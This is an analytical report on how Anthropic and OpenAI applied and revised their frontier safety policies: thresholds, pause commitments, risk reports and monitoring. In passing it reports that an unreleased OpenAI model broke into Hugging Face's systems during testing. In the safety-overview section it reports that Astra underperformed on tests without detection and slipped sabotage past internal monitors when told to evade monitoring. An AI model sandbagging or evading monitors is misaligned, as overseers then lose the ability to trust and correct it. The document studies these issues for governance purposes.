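In its early policies, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model had reached that threshold, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

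Anthropic had been preparing for months, and had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would screen users' questions and the main model's answers in real time. Slower checks would go through conversations afterwards, with a cheap model passing suspicious ones to a better model. Staff would respond quickly when someone found a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic planned to protect the weights by requiring more than one person to approve access and by planting fake weights that would expose an intruder. Many of the security measures were already in place.

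The policy also treated a model as above a threshold if Anthropic couldn't show that it was below. In May the company therefore knew that it had to act and how. Anthropic later credited the policy with making it develop better classifiers, and found the burden reasonable. It was judging its own policy, but the claim is believable because no law then required these safeguards and Anthropic mentions no accident that prompted them. The approaching threshold may also have affected the policy, since Anthropic narrowed the policy's security standard only eight days before it acted.

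### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic acted without establishing whether the model had crossed the threshold, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Passing the quick biology tests no longer shows whether a model has crossed the threshold.

An example with invented numbers shows how a test can lose its value. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model could really help someone make a weapon, and 95% of models that could would pass a quick test of biological knowledge. If only 20% of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the chance of danger from 30% to 67%. Once harmless models have improved enough that 90% of them pass the same test, a pass raises the chance only to 31%.

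A laboratory trial is more informative because it measures practical work, but the one Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models had come out by the time it ended. Even when the results are clear, a slow study can confirm a danger in current models more easily than it can rule one out, because a stronger model probably gives dangerous help if an older one does, but may also do so when the older one is harmless.

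OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 48% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Twelve specialists with doctorates also took the test, and a score of 36% would have placed the model at their 80th percentile. OpenAI thinks models may be nearing the test's limit and is considering retiring the test.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and rivals to act. Being unable to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold was enough reason for Anthropic to protect its own models, but it was a weak argument for persuading anyone else. Some companies added similar classifiers, but governments moved slowly. A policy can handle this uncertainty by treating the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic's did, but that is easier to accept when the safeguards are not too burdensome, as was the case here.

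### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

Anthropic had similar doubts in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below its lower threshold for AI research, which is the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

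Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on the same day as its determination that covered much of the same material. It could publish the report promptly because it had promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write one for every clearly more capable model.

That promise had a better trigger than the policy did. Applying the policy meant comparing a model with a human researcher across a whole job, while for the promise Anthropic only had to compare two models, which it could do by running the same tests on both. But comparing two models doesn't show how dangerous either one is. Anthropic also decides what counts as "clearly" more capable, so it could avoid a report by calling a new model a small improvement.

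Anthropic also handled the doubt differently than in 2025, when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the biological weapons threshold and treated it as if it had. This time it decided that the model was below the automated research threshold, but wrote the report anyway. This made little difference to readers of the report, but it left Anthropic free of any other duties attached to the threshold. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the threshold from its policy, so it never had to settle whether the model had crossed it.

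### OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing.

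In July, OpenAI had disclosed that during testing, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The two events overlapped, so it is hard to tell what prompted each of OpenAI's decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity |
| July | Disclosed the Hugging Face incident |
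| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra |
| 18 August | Announced changes to its framework and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence improved quickly during August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

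OpenAI's experts also gave Astra real software to attack and deliberately offered no advice. Astra took 29 hours to break through the protections of a browser that lacked some of the public version's defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition of the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems or a new kind of attack on such targets, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra was still below it. Its framework allows a judgement based on all the evidence, and OpenAI chose the more cautious conclusion that Astra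 had reached the threshold.

OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a decision in 25 days, while Anthropic was still uncertain about biological weapons nine months after it activated its safeguards. Much of the difference comes from what each company had to test. Experts can check in a laboratory within days whether an attack on a browser works, but nobody can test as directly whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen.

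### What the threshold changed and what the incident changed

The Hugging Face incident prompted the best-known response, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well). In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI dates the pause from the incident. The system card gives the same order of events, with strict controls on training first and the doubts about Astra soon after.

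OpenAI kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it wanted more evidence from smaller runs before going ahead with the largest. It gave both the incident and the threshold as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders can't tell how long either one alone would have delayed the runs.

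The causes of the monitoring rules are easier to identify. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. The threshold probably led to the extension, which covers only Astra, the model near the threshold, while the original rule covers several models.

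Detectors first inspect a model's internal activity for every word or part of a word it produces. More powerful AI systems then examine anything suspicious and alert staff if they find a likely breach of a critical boundary. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) as the work being monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine", which makes it sound larger than it is, because work that OpenAI doesn't monitor needs no extra compute. If the monitored work takes 1,000 chips, monitoring it takes roughly another 200. That is still enough that a company would hesitate to adopt monitoring without a strong reason.

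Political pressure was growing at the same time. A 10 August article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) describes US lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at several companies. Anthropic had also disclosed incidents, but it thought its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Political pressure alone therefore didn't make every company pause. This is weak evidence that the threshold led OpenAI to pause, because the companies' incidents differed.

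### An unfinished instruction

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity. For a model rated Critical, it requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

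OpenAI slowed development by pausing the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, and let other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the slowdown as something the framework required, but the framework, read literally, required more than a slowdown.

OpenAI could answer that the order to halt never applied. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, and the framework calls for the company to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross one. By the time OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it had safeguards that it considered sufficient. OpenAI could not have given this answer under a rule like Anthropic's in 2025, which treated a threshold as crossed if the company could not rule it out.

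OpenAI can also lift the order easily, because it writes the standard for doing so. A separate rule requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. An internal group of senior staff makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The public got a summary of the company's report on the safeguards. There was also a dispute about who was doing this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

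OpenAI put substantial safeguards on Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and OpenAI initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed, and it sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors. Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests overall, but monitoring, one of the company's main safeguards, was becoming less reliable as the models improved.

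### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* calls this a rewrite and notes that most of the document dates from 2023. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework by early December. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still "working on a framework". It wanted developers to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and offered some first guidelines. The similarly named *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which OpenAI published in May, explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It leaves the Preparedness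 Framework as the foundation rather than replacing it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has got online. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time before the order, and under the August rules staff could take half an hour to decide whether an alert was real.

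*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) describes OpenAI's newest proposal, a series of thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before continuing. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet said where that threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

The April 2025 framework still contains the sentence "We do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability", which has been untrue since September at the latest. A legislator who used the framework to decide how urgently to regulate would be acting on a false assumption, so the document is stale in the strict sense. The safeguards OpenAI uses are described across at least five posts and a system card, and readers have to work out which statements are still current. OpenAI's practice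 became stricter while its policy stayed the same, which is better than the reverse, but outsiders have no single current text to hold it to.

### How much warning the companies had

| | Anthropic, biological weapons | Anthropic, AI research | OpenAI, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | May 2025: could not rule it out | February 2026: not crossed | September 2026: crossed |
| Response planned in advance | Published seven months earlier | Promised at the previous model's launch | Only an order to halt |
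| What the company did | Activated stricter safeguards | Published a risk report | Paused some work, limited access |
| Likely cause | The threshold | The earlier promise | The incident and the threshold |

OpenAI's doubts about Astra came about six months after it released its first High model in cybersecurity. Anthropic had published its ASL-3 plans only seven months before it needed them, so six months was probably enough for OpenAI to write down what a Critical model would require. OpenAI had also prepared for an earlier threshold in June 2025, when it outlined the stronger safeguards it was putting in place as its models approached High in biology.

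The late start delayed the release of Astra, and the security work brought what OpenAI called "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI largely protected the public by holding the release until its safeguards were ready. But its own staff were already running Astra when the test results came in, so the model had dangerous abilities before the strictest controls were in place.

A threshold that requires safeguards during development therefore has to take effect before the dangerous model exists. OpenAI would have to act on a forecast, or on a test result from a weaker model, in line with the lead-time calculation. Its framework calls for "extreme caution" with models OpenAI expects to become Critical. In August, however, the company announced its strictest controls only after testing the model itself.

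### The next Critical thresholds

The framework has the same halt requirement for Critical models in biology and in AI self-improvement, so OpenAI has two more standards to write. It has started on the biology standard. It is developing four threat scenarios, has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, and is considering which further safeguards it might need.

OpenAI has also begun using new biology tests based on unpublished laboratory data, which models can't have memorised. GPT-6 Astra scored below the warning level on all of them. It came closer on an older test, scoring 0.528 against a warning level of 0.6, but Sol had scored 0.529, so there was no sign of rapid progress. OpenAI set the warning levels for the new tests partly by surveying 14 experts, and described the task as difficult. It also retired an earlier test after finding that the name of a setting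 revealed how many correct answers to look for. OpenAI may have time to specify the Critical safeguards before a model needs them, but it can't be sure that its tests will detect when one does.

The self-improvement threshold will be harder to use. A model can reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The framework's example is matching the improvement from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in four weeks, and the company must be able to sustain that speed for several months. If the company waited three months to confirm that the speed had lasted, it would have built about three new generations before the order to halt took effect.

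## Commitments that depend on rivals, and whether a revisable policy binds

An order to halt, like any promise to pause, has little effect on a company while its models are harmless. It starts to matter when a pause would mean losing customers and perhaps the company's lead, and by then the people who can rewrite the order have the most reason to do so.

### What makes a promise bind

Suppose a pause would cost a company $500 million, and its leaders value the added safety at $200 million. Without a promise to pause, they would carry on. If breaking such a promise would cost them $1 billion in lost trust and departing staff, they will pause. But if they can rewrite the policy, explain their reasons and lose only $100 million of goodwill, they will do that and carry on.

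A company therefore keeps a promise to pause only if doing so costs it less than either breaking or rewriting the promise. Let C be the cost of pausing, B the value the company puts on the added safety, R the cost of openly breaking the promise and W the cost of rewriting it. The company pauses only if C − B is less than both R and W. If C is below B, it would pause even without the promise. In the example, a promise that nobody can rewrite changes the company's decision if the pause costs between $200 million and $1.2 billion. If the company can rewrite the promise for $100 million, that range shrinks to between $200 million and $300 million.

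Rewriting a policy can take a long time. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, started pushing for the change a year before it took effect. But the public may first see a weaker rule on the day it takes effect. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text on or before its effective date.

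A notice period would discourage companies from weakening their policies. If a weaker rule took effect only after 90 days, and never for a model already in training, a company couldn't use it to escape a pause it already faced. Corrections and stricter rules could still take effect at once. Someone outside management would have to decide which changes count as weaker, since Anthropic has previously listed a dropped duty under "Clarified".

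### Two companies and one condition

Conditions about rivals are meant to address a different problem, which is that a less careful company may overtake one that pauses. In this invented example, companies A and B each choose whether to pause. Higher numbers are better for the company and reflect both its profits and its share of the danger.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
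| A continues | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A promises to pause whatever happens, B does best by continuing, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If A promises to pause only as long as B does, B gets 3 by pausing and 1 by continuing, so it pauses. The condition helps here because B can no longer gain by continuing while A pauses.

This works only if A can see what B is doing and B trusts A to keep its word. AI companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so the result depends on what each does when it can't tell whether the other has paused. Suppose both promise to pause unless they have strong evidence that the other is continuing. With no evidence either way, both pause and each gets 3. If they instead promise to pause if they have strong evidence that the other is pausing, then with no evidence both continue and each gets 1, though neither has broken its promise.

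Karnofsky doubts that the AI industry fits this table. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. If B prefers to continue whatever A does, no condition A sets will get B to pause. At most, the condition spares A a sacrifice that wouldn't have stopped B.

### The conditions as written

Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes the policy's example, in which the recklessness of "a clearly bad actor" was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. The second version replaced this exception with a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones.

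An appendix to Version 3.0 describes what Anthropic will do in three scenarios. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

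OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective.

| | What must be true of rivals | Who decides, and on what evidence | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
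| Anthropic, 2023 | A bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Makes its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | One is past a threshold, or nearly, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic; a forecast is enough | Acknowledges the overall risk and urges the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None is close, or all those at the top have strong safeguards | Anthropic, on "clear" or "strong" evidence | No separate notice; its regular risk reports must discuss rivals if they affect a decision |
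| OpenAI, 2025 | One has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, after rigorously confirming the change | Publicly acknowledges the adjustment |

The 2026 conditions work in the opposite direction from the others. As GovAI points out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. In the two-company example, the default changes from pausing to continuing. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies, so the default will matter a lot.

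The scenarios also leave a gap when Anthropic is tied with two rivals, one careful and one careless. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. Yet a close race with a careless rival is probably the most dangerous of these situations.

OpenAI's clause is better in two respects. A release is a public event that outsiders can check, and OpenAI has to announce that it is using the clause. But the test of overall risk is weaker than it sounds. If ten developers each loosen their safeguards and add a 1% chance of catastrophe, each can call its own contribution small, but together they add almost 10% if the risks are independent. And if OpenAI only has to stay more protective than the careless rival, it could weaken its safeguards almost to that rival's level.

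Anthropic changed its policy without using the exception it contained. In July 2026 it still wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while others continued, "has not yet arisen". To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to argue that a particular rival was creating serious danger, an accusation it could avoid by rewriting the policy.

### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

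The biggest change was that Anthropic dropped the promise to pause that had opened its old policy. GovAI notes that it is now unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead.

The revised policy kept all existing safeguards, including those against biological weapons, along with the Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for staff to report violations anonymously. It split a single set of promises into two lists, one of things Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of things it thinks every developer should do. The two lists compare as follows in version 3.4.

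| When AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current safeguards or better | Show that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| Replace rare experts in making new ones | Extend those safeguards to more uses and brief policymakers | Show the same for well-funded groups, with security close to RAND's SL4 |
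| Sabotage high-stakes work | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate research | Complete a set of safety projects and report on them | Protect against top states and against insiders, including the chief executive |

SL4 is meant to stop states from stealing model weights, and is one level below the security standard that RAND considers impossible today. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations in the first and third rows, but won't guarantee it. It doesn't say it expects to meet them in the other two rows, which involve the most dangerous abilities. For automated research it expects only to "lead the industry", which a company can do while falling well short of what it thinks is safe.

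### The roadmap so far

The safety projects are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic grades publicly. Missing a goal would embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't trigger a pause. The table shows what had happened to seven goals by October, according to the roadmap's update log and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
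| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Plan a mock research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check systematically that Claude's training follows its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
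| Beat outside testers at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |

Five of the seven goals were met, more or less on time. Some were easy, and Anthropic had been "highly confident" about the first two. The jailbreak goal was harder and had a real test, which compared Anthropic's automated system with the best human attempts to get past three generations of safeguards on eight questions. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two each time, while the human testers had taken weeks or months.

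The two weaker results show how hard it is to judge a goal that its author can change. Anthropic postponed the mock environment ten days before the deadline, saying that the staff could do more good on general security. That may well be true, but a team that was behind schedule could give the same reason. When Anthropic later recorded the goal as broadly achieved, it admitted that it had not focused on the physical security that the project was supposed to include.

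Anthropic's goal for Claude's training had included a regular review of training data. Anthropic stopped doing this routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. That is a sensible reason to stop, and a rigid policy would have required the reviews to continue. But Anthropic also did less adversarial testing than it had intended, and it retired the whole goal 18 days after the deadline. In July it had already loosened one part of the goal in an edit it described as a clarification. Under the original wording, Anthropic had to publish changes to Claude's principles within 90 days of making them internally. After the edit, the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on them.

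Another drawback of roadmap goals, compared with if-then commitments, is that they have calendar dates, so they don't come due sooner if AI improves faster than expected. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its October roadmap that AI might automate top-level research as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have reached most of its goals by then. When it determined in November that it had met the research threshold, two relevant goals, automated investigation of attacks and AI monitoring of all critical development work, were not due until 1 January.

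### What a Risk Report has to admit

Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to make up for the lost promise by showing the public how much risk the company is taking. Each must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The company has also promised to disclose when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Under the old policy, admitting a high risk would have implied a duty to pause.

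If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with theirs, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it. But no level of risk in a report automatically stops a model.

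The reports also create a smaller obligation. Once Anthropic describes a safeguard in a report, it must keep the safeguard or record the change, usually in a later report. Karnofsky has seen an earlier document of this kind influence everyday decisions. When someone proposed relaxing a safeguard, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

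Karnofsky argues that a rigid promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing later only if its author correctly predicted what the right thing would be, and that otherwise it gets in the way of doing the right thing. He thinks the old policy's emphasis on protecting model weights may have led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have made the whole company more secure.

The stronger safeguards for future models had a worse effect because they were too far out of reach to motivate anyone. Protecting weights against state-backed thieves within about two years looked impossible without something close to a pause. According to Karnofsky, staff could either try long shots that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope they wouldn't need the full standard soon. He thinks the policy worked for jailbreak defences because those were difficult but possible.

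He also says that the prospect of a pause put enormous pressure on the company to find that its models were below the thresholds. He felt that pressure but doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions. A simple calculation shows how such pressure can affect a finding without anyone lying. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, C the company's loss from declaring a crossing by mistake, and H its loss from missing a real one. A company that weighs these losses will declare a crossing when p is greater than C / (C + H). If the loss from a mistaken declaration is a ninth of the loss from a missed crossing, the company will declare a crossing when the chance is above 10%. If a mistaken declaration means a long pause and the loss is nine times as large, the company will wait until the chance is above 90%.

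Anthropic's decisions fit this pattern. In 2025, when the safeguards were manageable, it activated them without knowing whether it had to. In November 2026, nine months after it stopped promising to pause, it declared, partly based on forecasts, that it had met the research threshold. The evidence of faster research had also become much stronger by then, so the policy change may not have influenced the declaration.

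Even if the pressure was real, Anthropic could have kept the pause and let someone who wouldn't lose out from pausing decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Its policy says that outside bodies should ideally judge developers' safety arguments. In September 2026 it gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anthropic could also let them decide when a model has crossed a threshold, though few organisations are qualified and independent enough.

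### Critics and replies

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, which also had an exception in case rivals were careless. He accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression of a firm promise to pause. His reply shows that Anthropic was within its rights, but it doesn't help someone who took a job there because of the promise. The commitment was at the start of the document and the exception was in a footnote, so readers had good reason to take the commitment seriously.

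GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything like the roadmap or the Risk Reports. Karnofsky thinks there is little to lose, because he doesn't believe any leading company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. He hopes that rivals will copy the reports instead. So far there is no clear sign of the weakening GovAI feared. Google DeepMind raised a security requirement less than two months later, and OpenAI's framework still includes the order to halt development of Critical models, though the update OpenAI has promised will be a better test of GovAI's concern.

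Mowshowitz also doubts that the new goals constrain Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes of the roadmap, "I don't see anything on this map that seems likely to importantly bind", since Anthropic already cares about safety as it understands it. On this view, the company would pursue these goals even without committing to them. He thinks the regular reports and the required approval from senior executives, the board and the trust matter more. Karnofsky's experience suggests that public goals can still make a difference inside a large company. Defending against jailbreaks required work from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

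A deeper disagreement is whether a careful company makes the world safer by staying at the front. Suppose a careless developer creates a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careful one adds another 2%. The careful developer makes the public safer by continuing only if it lowers the other's risk by more than two percentage points, for example through research or practices that the other copies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that staying at the front does make the world safer. He says that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon become interested in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to lead on safety in this way also pushes others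 to race towards superintelligence. He adds that by Amodei's own account the strategy still works, though less well, from second place. Neither of them can measure how much the strategy improves other companies' safety or how much it speeds up the race, so the question remains unsettled.

GovAI's researchers first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why, and they preferred the third. They wanted more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on the roadmap goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. They also thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it really believes no company can solve the problem alone.

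This verdict depends on the assumption that Anthropic wouldn't have paused. The documents show that it withdrew the promise, but not what it would have done if it had kept the promise, or what its motives were. In its announcement, Anthropic blamed unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that no company could meet alone. Karnofsky says the main reason was to fix design flaws. But a company that only wanted to avoid an expensive pause could have made the same changes and given the same reasons.

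The promise would probably have applied within nine months. Karnofsky says that the old policy's upper research threshold, which the current one resembles, was generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. If the old policy had still been in force in November, Anthropic would probably have had to pause, invoke its exception or argue that the threshold wasn't met.

### The six-week delay

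On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei called the decision proactive and that the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

Supporters of a flexible policy can say that Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model without a rule that forced it to. But Anthropic also chose how long to wait and how much safety and security progress would be enough. It may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), and nobody outside the company can check whether it is satisfied.

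Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. If investors reward caution, pausing alone may hurt a company less than the argument for version 3.0 assumed. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially about the effects of a year's pause. OpenAI had also slowed down on its own in August. Neither company waited for proof that the other would do the same, which is more encouraging than the two-company example would suggest, although both delays were short.

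Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei calls this a first small step and an experiment, and he wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of the offer "very nearly makes me speechless". He optimistically assumes six generations of models, and even then the waits would add up to only 84 days. The difference between 14 days and 60 is at least a rough measure of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

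### The next deadlines

Anthropic's proposal on outside evaluators is due on 15 December, and a framework for controlling the pace of AI development is due on 15 January. The two safety goals due on 1 January are more revealing, because the training delay should end at about the same time. If Anthropic hasn't met them and postpones training again, that would support Karnofsky's view that a company can take its goals seriously without binding itself. If it starts training after lowering or missing the goals, the critics will have a clear case where the old kind of promise might have made a difference.

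Later Risk Reports will provide another test of whether the policy binds. If Anthropic reports a high absolute risk and then makes a real sacrifice to reduce it, the reports are restraining it in some of the ways the promise to pause was supposed to. They are not if it reports one high risk after another and goes ahead each time because its rivals are doing the same.

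## National AI strategies followed over time

A government can inherit a national AI strategy that it campaigned against, whereas the executives who rewrite a company's safety policy are usually the ones who wrote it. A national strategy can also fall out of use while it stays on an official website. Governments have been publishing AI strategies since 2017, almost three times as long as AI companies have published safety policies, so more of the national strategies are no longer useful.

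### How often governments revise

Radu counted eight governments as having a second-generation strategy: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The count depends on what qualifies as an update. Radu dates Singapore's update to between 2020 and 2022, although Singapore published its second national strategy in December 2023.

In *Charting the AI Landscape* (2026), Radu counted more than 80 countries with an AI strategy by mid-2025 and compared 25 of them on eight subjects, which included regulation, funding and skills but not monitoring or revision. In *AI governance pathways* (2026), she examined four countries that were among the first to revise their strategies and found that their approaches to international governance were converging. Both studies compare what strategies contain, so they reveal little about what leads a government to revise one.

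The OECD's *Set enabling conditions for AI development and uptake in the European Union* has better evidence, drawn from a survey of all 27 EU governments and interviews with officials. By December 2024, 24 of the 27 had adopted a strategy. About half reported that generative AI had prompted them to revise their strategy. More than half had evaluated their strategy in some way, but fewer than half used well-defined indicators of progress, and only 12 had a dedicated budget.

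The OECD's list of dates also allows a rough estimate of how long a strategy lasts. Ten countries had updated theirs at least once by the end of 2024, and the first update came after three and a half years on average. The true average is longer, because this one leaves out strategies that countries had not yet updated, such as Sweden's from 2018 and those of Lithuania, Malta and Portugal from 2019. The list describes Latvia's 2020 strategy as "considered outdated".

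Seven of the ten issued an update in 2024. The updates would probably have been more spread out if each government had followed its own timetable, so the bunching suggests that they were reacting to the same thing. The obvious candidate is ChatGPT, released in November 2022, but the EU also adopted its AI Act in 2024, and governments had to prepare for that regardless of their views on chatbots.

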